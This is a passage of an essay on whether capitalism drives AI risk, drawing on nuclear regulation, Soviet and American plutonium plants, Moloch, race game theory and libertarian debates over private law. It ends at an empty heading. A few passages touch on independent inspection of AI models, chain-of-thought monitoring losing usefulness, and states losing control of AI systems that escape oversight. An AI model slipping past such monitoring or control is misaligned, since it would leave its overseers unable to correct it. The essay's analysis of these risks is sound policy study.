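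The third study had the opposite result. Until the late 1990s, regulators set prices for power from American nuclear plants to cover the owners' costs. Several states then opened their electricity markets, and about half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales, on measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse, and on some measures it improved.

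The profit motive may have made reactors safer. A 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $1.2 million a day when power sells for $50 a megawatt-hour, and nothing when a fault shuts it down. An owner with regulated prices had less to lose from a shutdown. Good maintenance therefore helps both safety and sales, much as reducing chatbot errors does in Tsoy's model.

Hausman's study, though, measures warning signs rather than accidents. Suppose that a serious accident happens once in 10,000 years of running a reactor. Fifty reactors running for ten years would then have about a 5 per cent chance of one. If careless new owners had doubled the risk, the chance would have been about 10 per cent, and the most likely outcome would still have been no accident. The study is therefore good evidence about the everyday faults that lead to disasters, but much weaker evidence about disasters.

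| | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | What customers want from the inspector | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | The driver | The driver | A pass | More lenient |
| Credit ratings | The company being rated | The company being rated | A high rating | Less accurate, though later work disputes it |
| Nuclear plants | The government | Mostly the plants, through compulsory fees | Nothing; they only buy electricity | No decline in safety |

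In all three industries, private owners sought profit and companies paid for their own inspection. Nuclear plants cover most of the budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that inspects them. Nuclear power differs because an operator who dislikes a strict inspector cannot hire another one. The commission keeps its own inspectors at the plants permanently, and it can order a reactor to close.

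Three industries are too few to prove that safety depends on who chooses the inspector, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the idea. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change this for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories then polluted less, though they were still private firms selling in competitive markets.

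### Who inspects an AI model

AI developers test their own models, write their own safety reports, and decide which outsiders get access. In that respect they are more like the Gujarat factories before the experiment than like a nuclear plant. Mills reports that independent safety groups face distrust because some evaluators have close ties to the industry and share its investors and funders. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to see its unreleased models has a reason not to offend it, even if nobody mentions this.

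In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust in handling sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. The three accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, the Associated Press reported that October. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dispute would be less worrying if METR had a legal right to the information and did not depend on what staff were allowed to tell it.

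Copying the nuclear arrangement would settle who picks the inspector, but not what the inspector should look for. Nuclear inspectors know what a worn pump or a cracked pipe means. The nearest equivalent for AI is the chain of thought. For now, even an inspector whom no company could dismiss would have to rely on it, and Pachocki expects it to become less and less useful.

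## The same dangers without capitalism

If capitalism were a necessary cause of the dangers in AI, states without it should have avoided similar dangers in other technologies. We can test this against the Soviet Union, which abolished nearly all private ownership of industry, and against the huge projects the United States has at times run without a market. Governments that ran dangerous plants themselves often kept inspectors out, whereas American nuclear inspectors work for a government that doesn't own the power plants.

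### Two plutonium plants

The Manhattan Project was the American government's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. The government set the goal, paid for the work and was the only customer. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the project's plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

The historian Kate Brown compares Hanford with Mayak, its Soviet counterpart in the Urals, in her book *Plutopia*. In Carnegie Council's *Plutopia* (2017), an interview about the book, she describes Richland, the town for Hanford's workers, which the federal government owned and companies ran. It had no elections or private property, and visiting journalists asked whether it was fascism or socialism.

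Used uranium fuel comes out of a reactor full of short-lived radioactive isotopes, so plants leave it under water until most of them have decayed. The recommended time was 90 days, according to the Wilson Center's *Plutopia*, a summary of a talk by Brown, but Hanford shortened it under wartime pressure in 1944. Iodine-131, one of the most harmful isotopes, decays by half every eight days, so a quarter is left after 16 days and about one part in 2,400 after 90 days. In 1949, four years after the war, Hanford deliberately processed fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days, to see whether it could trace the isotopes as they spread across the state.

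Work at Mayak was even more rushed. According to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*, construction of its first reactor began in November 1945, the reactor started up in June 1948, and the plant extracted its first weapons-grade plutonium in February 1949. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* reports that until 1953 its workers received an average external dose of around 200 milligrays a year or more, about ten times today's usual limit for radiation workers. The average in recent decades has been no more than 5 milligrays a year.

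Kojevnikov (2014) writes in *Plutopia forever*, a review of Brown's book, that when Mayak's waste store filled up in 1949, the plant's managers did not dare interrupt production. They poured the waste into the Techa river instead. About 98 per cent of the radioactivity released into the river went in between December 1949 and November 1951, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*. Some 28,000 people downstream farmed with the water, washed in it and drank it. In 1957 a waste tank overheated and exploded.

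Brown estimates that each plant released about 350 million curies over four decades, compared with 50 to 100 million at Chernobyl. A curie measures how fast atoms decay, not how much harm they do, so neither plant was necessarily worse for human health than Chernobyl. But the two plants polluted on roughly the same scale under opposite economic systems, and Brown thinks most of the pollution came from normal operation, not accidents.

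The plants also avoided blame in similar ways. Both gave the dirtiest jobs to people who would soon leave, mainly soldiers and prisoners at Mayak and migrant workers and soldiers at Hanford, and neither tracked what happened to them afterwards. Brown found one whistleblower at Mayak in four decades and none at Hanford before the 1980s. The rivalry also helped both plants get money, because whenever one risked a budget cut, the other would make a breakthrough that frightened politicians into paying.

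The differences between the American and Soviet cases don't all favour one side. Near Hanford, land speculators got contaminated land irrigated and sold to farmers, who knew nothing of the risk. Soviet doctors recognised a chronic form of radiation sickness and limited the time workers spent in dangerous areas, while American doctors were reluctant to accept the diagnosis. But Soviet officials also left villagers on the banks of the Techa River for two generations and studied their illnesses.

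The Manhattan Project also continued after its original reason for hurrying was gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. Almost none of his colleagues followed him, and the project tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

### An anthrax leak and a reactor test

*Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that President Richard Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons in November 1969. A treaty banning such weapons took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly expanded its programme. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the programme and defected in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

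In spring 1979, workers at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. The machines ran as usual for several hours and blew anthrax over a ceramics factory and a nearby town. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

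Any factory can lose track of a filter, and *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax leak to a miscommunication. But secrecy kept the victims and their neighbours from learning what had made them ill, and the plant existed only because Soviet officials believed they were in a biological weapons race, which the United States had already left. The leak is the only well-documented accident of its kind since the Biological Weapons Convention, but we can't infer much from that about how often such accidents happen, because the same secrecy would hide others.

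Chernobyl was an ordinary power station with no foreign rival. Its managers accepted the fourth reactor as finished in December 1983, before the year-end deadline, although it had not passed a test of its emergency power supply. In April 1986 they tried the test again. The grid controller asked them to keep supplying power into the evening, which left the test to a night shift that had not prepared for it. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods' graphite tips briefly raised the reactor's power, and the reactor exploded.

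The designers had known about this effect since a test at another plant in 1983, but the operating instructions did not warn the control room operators. In 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers mostly blamed the operators. In 1992, they put much more weight on the design and on poor attitudes to safety throughout the Soviet nuclear industry.

| | Who ran it | What drove speed | What weakened safety |
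|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford | Companies under government contract | War with Germany, then rivalry with the Soviet Union | Secrecy and production goals |
| Mayak | Soviet state | Rivalry with the United States | Secrecy and managers afraid to stop production |
| Sverdlovsk | Soviet army | Suspicion that the United States was cheating | Secrecy and careless maintenance |
| Chernobyl | Soviet ministry | Deadlines and demand for power | A known fault that nobody explained to the operators |

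A private utility owned the Three Mile Island reactor, whose core partly melted in 1979, but a thick containment building kept nearly all of the radioactivity inside. American regulators required such buildings, and the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had nothing equivalent. So a profit-seeking owner under strict outside rules did much less damage than a state that regulated itself, which is the opposite of what we would expect if capitalism were the cause of such dangers.

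### Moloch

In 2014 Scott Alexander proposed a wider cause, which he named Moloch after the god who devours people in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". Many readers think Moloch stands for capitalism. Alexander thought that was a big part of it but did not quite fit. His examples include capitalism, listed fifth, along with arms races, cancer and governments that cut taxes to attract each other's businesses.

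In each case, competitors can gain an edge by giving up something else they value. Those who refuse fall behind, until everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody has an edge any more. In one of Alexander's examples, rats fill an island until food runs short. A group that stops making art to spend more time looking for food outlives the artists, and after a few generations no rat makes art.

Alexander lists four things that limit the destructive competition he calls Moloch. Resources may be so plentiful that nobody has to compete hard. Cruelty may have physical limits, since starving workers get little done. Competitors may have to please people to win, as firms please customers and politicians please voters. People can also coordinate through a government or another body that makes rules and punishes those who break them. He expects technology to weaken all of these except perhaps coordination.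 For example, a coffee plantation that replaces its pickers with robots no longer needs to pay pickers enough to live on.

On this diagnosis, the danger comes from competition without a common authority, and private ownership is one setting for it. Alexander admits that the remedy is dangerous too, because an authority strong enough to end every harmful competition might turn out to be a Stalin. He was fairly sympathetic to the argument that a monarch stands outside all competitions because he has already won them. Readers replied that no ruler is outside competition, because he depends on generals and officials and has to keep beating the people who want to replace him.

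The Soviet cases support those readers. Stalin's government had authority over everyone at Mayak, yet the plant's managers poured waste into a river because they were afraid to miss a target. At Chernobyl, one government controlled the designers, the plant and the grid, with no competing firms and no arms race. A common authority can stop people from racing only if it learns what they are doing, and officials whose careers depend on reporting success have a strong reason to hide problems.

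Zvi Mowshowitz has objected that people who despair over Moloch treat every competition as perfect, as if anyone who refused a sacrifice that would help them compete would be eliminated. In reality, kingdoms don't always expand until they collapse. DuPont took on Hanford for a dollar, and Alphabet could release a model a few months late and survive.

An essay that a newcomer posted to an AI safety forum in 2025 argued that competition, with capitalism as the catalyst, makes alignment impossible because a developer who limits its system will lose to one who does not. Several people replied that blaming capitalism was too narrow. One predicted that a group of communist states would fail in the same way, as would a communist world government if its researchers and leaders still competed for budgets and prestige.

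The essay's author mostly agreed, and wrote that socialism or communism could also have built AGI, though probably more slowly. Another participant had assumed that the argument about profit and races would not apply without capitalism, but accepted a correction when someone pointed out that many nations with no central authority over them would race anyway.

Other replies challenged the word "impossible". One pointed out that nobody wants an AI they can't control, so there is commercial pressure to make AI controllable. Another asked why, if competition can make people choose suicide, chief executives don't poison their staff to please the shareholders. He thought AI developers race because they don't believe the race is suicidal, so convincing them that it is would end it.

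That is probably too optimistic, since the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model know the odds and race anyway. But "impossible" is also too strong, because Fudenberg and Koh found conditions under which two selfish firms can keep each other to a safe pace, and a government could impose one on both.

### When the competitors are states

No authority can order rival governments to slow down, as a government can order its own firms to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of a race between the United States and China: either country could lose; the race could start a war, for instance if one side feared that the other was about to gain a permanent lead; and both could lose control of the AI systems they were rushing to build. The paper quotes a warning that officials who see defeat as worse than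 disaster might accept a double-digit chance of losing control, as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The usual argument for such a programme is that whoever controls AGI could dominate everyone else, so a state must race because its rival might. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is not in any state's own interest. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume and correct them in two steps.

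| What a state gets if | Supporters' view | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting that a lead would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| it races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The supporters' column is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is worse in the middle column because a race adds the risks of nuclear war, misuse and runaway AI, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. In the last column, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, although it is still better off racing against one that doesn't.

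Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a country's lead in AI would last. AI companies can't currently stop a determined foreign state from stealing their models. A country about to fall hopelessly behind might sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres. And if AI systems improved themselves very quickly, the leading country might lose control of them and so have no advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the numbers only rank the outcomes. The result depends on an exact tie between racing alone and mutual restraint, so the dilemma would return if racing alone were worth slightly more. If a shared catastrophe were worse than losing to the rival, which they think possible, a state should hold back even when its rival races. Their argument works best as a reason not to start racing, because each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and racing makes the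 other side more likely to race.

It isn't clear that China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest that it is trying to get there first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which want lighter rules at home.

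This is one of the better arguments for the view that capitalism is the cause, because it suggests private companies may be talking governments into a race. But any organisation whose budget depends on an enemy has a reason to exaggerate the threat. The managers at Mayak had no shareholders, and they also benefited from a frightening rival.

China is a poor test of whether the dangers of AI require capitalism, because it has markets and private AI firms. The state published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it directs some of the investment, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which build some of the country's best models, are private companies that compete with each other. Since 2023 the government has required firms to pass a security review before offering many chatbots to the public, and to ensure that their output reflects "core socialist values". So a state can make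 private laboratories submit to checks before release, though these checks are largely about political content, which is what a government worried about its own stability would look for.

### A company that wanted limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic reversed the roles in most stories about capitalism and AI, where the company wants to go ahead and the state ought to stop it. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

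A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

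Private ownership gave Anthropic a way to object that employees of a state laboratory would not have had. Rotblat could leave the Manhattan Project, but he could not set conditions on the bomb. Anthropic could offer terms and had the money to go to court over them. Its independence was limited, though, because the government could punish it and buy from its competitors.

The case undermines the assumption that public control means more caution, because the state was the party that wanted fewer limits. It doesn't show that companies can be trusted to keep AI safe. Many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide what an army may do, and the dispute was about how people use a working AI system, not whether the system escapes control.

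### How much capitalism adds

Capitalism is therefore not necessary for dangers of this kind, but it could still make them larger or bring them sooner. Readers disagreed about whether it does when Lovely shared his 2024 cover story on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. One reader objected to framing the issue as capitalism against humanity, and cited Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl. He added that in 1980 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its output on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany. He also thought China's interest in AI had more to do with security and national ambition than with free markets.

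Someone else replied that capitalism should still produce AI faster, because progress depends mainly on accumulating computing power, and under capitalism the people who buy the computers keep the income from them. A planner could decide to spend a fifth of national output on chips, but officials would have little reason to, because they would gain no more from it than anyone else. The commenter mostly counted this in capitalism's favour, but noted that someone who fears fast progress could count it against capitalism.

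The scale of today's spending supports his view. The government's Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American output in its most expensive year. Anthropic, a single company, has promised to spend $895 billion in peacetime, largely with other people's money. Spread over seven years, that would also come to about 0.4 per cent of output a year.

The original objector accepted that capitalism probably advances AI faster, but doubted that the difference was large enough to make the economic system a useful way to think about extinction risk or worth trying to change. He gave no estimate, and a fairly small difference might matter. In Gan's model, a shared rule that delays the end of the takeoff by only a year cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than a third. A planned economy that reached that point a year later would get the same benefit only if it used the year for safety research,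 which Mayak's managers would probably not have done.

His argument about what to change is stronger. Replacing an economic system would take decades, if it happened at all, and the people who run the laboratories expect dangerous systems much sooner. A slowdown that applies to every laboratory could come faster, and it doesn't require agreement on who should own them.

Lovely conceded part of the objection. The philosopher David Chalmers had told him in an interview that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI, and Lovely said he had tried to describe the world as it is, without making many claims about how a different system would behave. But he found it interesting that the leading laboratories are all corporations. A firm mainly wants profit, and replacing workers with machines could raise profits enormously. A government also has to consider stability, popular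 support and its reputation abroad, all of which AGI might damage. He therefore expected firms to pursue AGI far more aggressively than governments would, and governments to be more willing to pay to reduce risks that fall on everyone.

This explains well why companies got there first, but it is less reassuring about what a government would do once it decided that AGI was a weapon. In 1949 the Soviet and American governments had many interests to weigh, including the health of people living downwind or downstream of their plutonium plants. Those people's health counted for very little, because secrecy kept them from knowing they had anything to complain about.

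## Why markets need rules, and whether states grow out of them

Most remedies for an AI race need a government to bind every laboratory to a common rule, make developers buy insurance, and send inspectors whom no company can dismiss. People who think of a free market as one the state leaves alone see each of these measures as a step away from it. Others answer that no market works without rules, so adding a few more changes nothing fundamental. Some go further and say a market without a state would soon produce one.

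People often claim both that markets need rules and that states grow out of markets, but the two claims need different evidence. A market could depend on rules without being able to produce a state, and a state could take over a market that had worked well without one.

### Smith, Hayek and Polanyi

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith gave the state three jobs: defending the country, protecting people from one another's injustice, and maintaining useful public works that would never repay a private investor. He thought trade rarely flourished for long where people felt insecure in their property or could not rely on the law to make debtors pay. A merchant who expects to lose half his shipments to thieves and defaulters has to double his prices to break even, and most of his customers will stop buying.

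Smith also supported some rules that stopped willing buyers and sellers from trading. He wanted the law to forbid banks to issue notes for very small sums, even to people who were happy to accept them, because a failing bank could ruin many poor customers. He admitted that this violated natural liberty, as did the law that made builders put up party walls to stop fire from spreading between houses. He defended both rules because a few people's freedom might "endanger the security of the whole society".

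The economist Friedrich Hayek, best known for arguing that planners can never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, also complained in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that dogmatic attachment to laissez-faire had done great harm to the liberal cause. He wrote that competition needs a carefully designed legal framework, including company and patent law as well as property and contract law, and that even the work of preventing fraud was unfinished. He accepted bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours, and he recognised that prices fail to account for the harm a factory's smoke does to people who never deal with the factory. But he opposed letting the government decide what should be produced, by whom and for whom.

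Karl Polanyi, an economic historian, published *The Great Transformation* in the same year and argued that the state had created the free market. "Laissez-faire was planned", he wrote, while the resistance to it was spontaneous. His examples include England's Poor Law of 1834, which aimed to make able-bodied poor people sell their labour by ending help outside the workhouse. The government needed a new national commission to make the parishes comply. Trade unions, landowners and public health reformers then pushed for protection from the market, each for their own reasons.

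People who blame capitalism for AI risk but hope to restrain it by law can take some comfort from Polanyi's history, which includes many cases in which people hurt by a market won rules against it. But those rules came after the damage. Responding afterwards works for AI harms such as lost jobs or dishonest chatbots, but not for an accident that leaves nobody alive to campaign for rules.

All three writers described markets inside states. Their accounts are good evidence that the markets we know depend on law, but they don't show that only a state can provide it. Knowledge Problem's blog post *GMU Economists Conflict on Hayek and the Discovery of Efficient Laws* quotes an argument by Edward Stringham and Todd Zywicki that Hayek should have been an anarchist. They reason that if competition discovers good prices, it should also discover good laws. Hayek admired the English common law, which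 judges worked out case by case, and for much of its history several kinds of court competed to hear cases. But many of those courts belonged to the king, so they competed under a state. Markets with little or no help from state courts are a better test.

### Merchants who judged each other

A medieval merchant could sell bad cloth at a distant fair and leave before the buyer unrolled it, and no court at home could reach him. Cheats would soon have run out of trading partners if everyone had known everyone else's record, but nobody could keep track of so many strangers. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, argued that private judges solved the problem by keeping the records themselves. Their example was the fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century.

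To illustrate the system with invented numbers, suppose an honest deal is worth 10 to each side, while a merchant who cheats gets 20 and his partner loses 10. Before trading, each pays the judge 1 to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments. A merchant who asked and was then cheated can sue, and the judge awards him 15. The judge has no police to make the cheat pay, but a cheat who refuses has an unpaid judgment on his record, and nobody will trade with him again.

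Suppose that after each fair a merchant has a 90 per cent chance of attending another. He can expect nine more fairs, worth 9 each after the judge's fee, or 81 in all, so he will pay 15 to keep them. Since he knows he would pay, cheating leaves him with 5 and honesty with 10. But if he is old and has only a 50 per cent chance of returning each time, his future trade is worth just 9. That is less than the 15 he would have to pay, so he will cheat, keep the 20 and not return.

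So reputation restrains people who have more to lose later than they can take now. It would only weakly restrain an AI company that expected to win the whole market with a single release.

It is doubtful that the fairs worked this way. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there, and concluded that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. Almendares (2025), reviewing the 1990 article in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes that some researchers doubt a common merchant code ever existed. The model still shows that private judges *could* support trade between strangers, but its best example no longer supports it.

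Seventeenth-century Amsterdam may be a better example. According to Stringham's essay *How Private Governance Made the Modern World Possible* (Cato Unbound, 2015), the authorities regarded much of the trade in shares as gambling, enforced only the simplest contracts, and even passed edicts against the market. Brokers went on trading and developed forward contracts, short sales and options, relying on the threat that a broker who broke his word would lose his business. The state still played a part, because the shares were in the Dutch East India Company, which owed its existence and its monopoly to a government charter. Brokers could bet on the shares without help from the courts because nobody disputed that the shares were real.

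### Iceland without a king

Iceland went further and had no executive. From 930 to 1262 it had a legislature and courts, but no king, army or police. The economist David Friedman has used it as an unusually pure case of privately enforced law. Victims or their families had to bring every case themselves, even for murder. A poor man could transfer his claim to somebody strong enough to pursue it. A killer who lost in court owed compensation, and if he refused to pay he became an outlaw whom anyone could kill. If his friends fought to protect him, every injury they inflicted brought a new lawsuit against them.

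Chieftains ran the courts and could sell their chieftaincies, which were private property. Farmers could choose which chieftain to follow, so chieftains had some reason to treat them well. The arrangement lasted for more than three hundred years, longer than most modern states have existed.

In the thirteenth century a few Icelandic families took control of most of the chieftaincies and fought each other until the Icelanders accepted the rule of the king of Norway. Friedman calculated that even in those decades of civil war, killings per head were roughly as common as murder in the United States in the 1970s. Gogłoza, in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, criticises modern anarchists who search history for a society like the one they want, but agrees that Iceland was a stateless society where people made and enforced law privately.

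Iceland therefore counts against the idea that law requires a state, but it supports the idea that trade requires law, because the Icelanders had a great deal of law. A system like theirs depends on an identifiable victim with a claim against an identifiable offender. The same is true of the fairs, where merchants could punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him. Villagers whose stream a dyer had poisoned would have had no trade to withhold from him. Most of the dangers of AI fall on people in the villagers' position, so private rules among AI companies and their customers would leave out the people safety rules are meant to protect.

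### Nozick's route from a market to a state

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the most careful attempt to show that a stateless market would turn into a state. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren 2026) traces his attempt to an open letter that Roy Childs wrote to the novelist Ayn Rand in 1969. Rand supported a small state but believed that nobody may start using force. Childs asked what such a state would do if somebody opened a rival police service. Closing the rival down would be starting force, but if the state let it operate, it would lose its monopoly and no longer be a state.

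Nozick took the challenge more seriously. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he started from a world with no government, in which everyone has rights and may enforce them. He then tried to reach a state without anyone's rights being violated:

1. People who don't want to defend themselves alone pay agencies to protect them, as they would pay for any other service.
2. Agencies clash when their clients quarrel. One of them may keep winning, or each may win close to its own base. If they are evenly matched, they tire of fighting and agree to accept the rulings of a common judge. Each area ends up with one dominant agency or one federation.
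3. The dominant agency forbids outsiders to punish its clients by methods that it considers unreliable or unfair. Nozick calls this an ultraminimal state.
4. That ban leaves the outsiders worse off, since they can no longer enforce their rights against the agency's clients. The agency compensates them by protecting them too, at a reduced price if necessary. It now protects nearly everyone in its area and allows nobody to overrule it, which makes it a minimal state.

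Competition normally leaves several firms in a market, but Nozick thought protection was different because its value is relative. People can still get to work in a second-best car, but clients of a weaker protection agency lose their disputes with clients of a stronger one. Customers therefore move to the strongest agency, which makes it stronger still.

Suppose an outsider spends 200 a year on protecting himself and the agency normally charges 500. If the agency stops him from acting against its clients but offers him protection from them for 200, he is no worse off. The other clients pay the remaining 300. Nozick regards this as compensation that the clients owe for the ban, although it looks like a tax on some people for the benefit of others.

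Warren distinguishes two things this story might show. One is that a state *could* arise without wronging anyone, which would refute anarchists who think every state without unanimous consent is unjust. The other is that a state *would* have arisen that way, which would help to justify actual states. Nozick wrote very little about which he meant. Warren thinks the early steps are possible but unlikely, and that the ban on risky methods violates the outsiders' rights either way.

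### Rothbard's objections

The economist Murray Rothbard, a leading free-market anarchist, rejected nearly every step of Nozick's argument. Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State* reprints his reply from *The Ethics of Liberty*. In his view, agencies would hardly ever fight, because wars are expensive and drive customers away. They would agree in advance on arbitrators, and thousands of arbitrators would not form a single judicial system. The United States already had more than 23,000 professional arbitrators, with no sign of a local monopoly. Childs added that Nozick might as well say that all the world's farmers together have a monopoly of food.

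Rothbard also argued from history that every state whose origin we know began in violence and conquest, and he quoted Thomas Paine's description of the first king as "the principal ruffian of some restless gang". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* includes the argument that if protection were naturally a monopoly, at least one state should have grown out of customers who signed up freely, and that none has.

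That objection seriously weakens the claim that markets do in fact turn into states by voluntary steps, but it does not refute the claim that they could.

The dispute over risk matters most for AI. Rothbard thought that once people may use force against someone merely for being dangerous, there is no natural place to stop. He asked why a government should not then ban alcohol, which makes people more likely to commit crimes, and compensate drinkers with free grape juice. Warren agrees with him, arguing that you may use force against an armed robber trying to get into your house, but not against a group of known robbers meeting for pizza, because they have only made a robbery more likely.

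On Rothbard's principle, nobody may use force to stop a laboratory from training a model that might escape its control until the model attacks somebody, and by then it may be too late. The libertarian argument about private nuclear weapons also depends on whether force is allowed before an attack. Nozick would let people forbid a risky activity in advance, but would sometimes require them to compensate the person they stopped. They should compensate an epileptic whom they forbid to drive, because driving is part of ordinary life, but they owe nothing to a man whom they stop from playing Russian roulette on other people.

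Rothbard is right that "risk" can be used to justify almost anything, and governments have abused it. But a principle that forbids action until the harm has happened only works if somebody can repair the harm afterwards. It suits burglary, where a court can order the stolen goods returned, much better than it suits a disaster that could destroy the courts.

### Would the protectors collude?

Tyler Cowen, whose case for economic growth Venkatesh disputed, gave a stronger reason than Nozick's to expect a monopoly. David Friedman had argued that private protection agencies could keep the peace by agreeing to arbitrate. In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* (1994), Cowen replied that agencies able to do that could also agree to rule together. He observed that shoppers don't mind if their supermarket is in a price war with another, but nobody wants a protection agency whose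 decisions other agencies ignore. A new agency therefore needs the cooperation of its established rivals, who can put it out of business by refusing to deal with it. Once they have done this to thieves and outlaws, they can do it to any agency that offers a lower price, then divide up the territory and start to tax.

Friedman thought there would be too many protection agencies for them to collude. Cowen replied that the many existing police forces and local governments cooperate well. He thought the number of courts of last resort mattered, not the number of agencies.

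Bryan Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, distinguished boycotting an agency of thieves from boycotting an honest agency that charges less. Each agency has its own reason to avoid the thieves, since dealing with them could get its employees killed. Boycotting the discounter means giving up good business to benefit the whole industry, so each agency would rather leave it to the others. Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, law, and the paradox of cooperation*, made this distinction central to their case. They argued that arbitration enforces itself, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, while a cartel has to stop its members from cheating.

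Caplan also doubted that protection agencies would need each other much. Most crime is local, so an agency in Los Angeles would rarely deal with one in Boston. Agencies would also earn money by guarding buildings and walking people home, and no network could take that income from them. Networks can also compete with each other, as Visa and Mastercard do.

Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, conceded that a cartel takes more organisation than arbitration, but denied that arbitration is as simple as keeping to one side of the road. A network has to decide who belongs, who the arbitrators are, which rules they apply and what happens to a member that ignores a ruling. With those procedures in place, the network can vote to keep out a new agency, which Cowen and Sutter call Young Guns, and expel any member that makes peace with it.

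Suppose, with invented numbers, that one member would save 30 a year by settling its disputes with Young Guns fairly, and that belonging to the network is worth 100 a year to it. The threat of expulsion is then enough to make it refuse to settle fairly, as long as the threat is believable. But if expelling the member would cost each of the others 10 a year in new disputes, and keeping Young Guns out is worth only 5 to each, they would rather let the member stay. Whether the network becomes a cartel depends on these amounts, which nobody knows for an industry that has never existed.

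Both sides therefore looked for parallels. Cowen and Sutter chose the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which American colleges formed in the early 1900s to make football less violent. It needed to write rules and identify colleges that broke them. It later used the same powers to limit what colleges could give their players, and in 1952 it approved punishments for those that paid more. Merchant guilds also organised boycotts to protect members from princes who stole from them, and many later kept out competitors.

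These parallels fit AI better than they fit anarchy. Laboratories that agreed to slow down for safety would need to share information, decide who was a member and punish cheats, as the colleges did. Although the agreement would start with a good purpose, it would also give its members the means to raise prices and exclude newcomers. James Miller wanted AI companies to collude because a cartel would innovate less, but the football example suggests that the cartel would not limit itself to safety.

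Robin Hanson's *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000) proposed private law under antitrust rules as a compromise. He thought that network effects might well be weak, but that the danger of collusion was serious enough to put most people off private law. His compromise would probably reduce that danger, but somebody above the agencies would have to enforce the antitrust rules, and such an enforcer would already be most of a state.

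### Bandits who settle down

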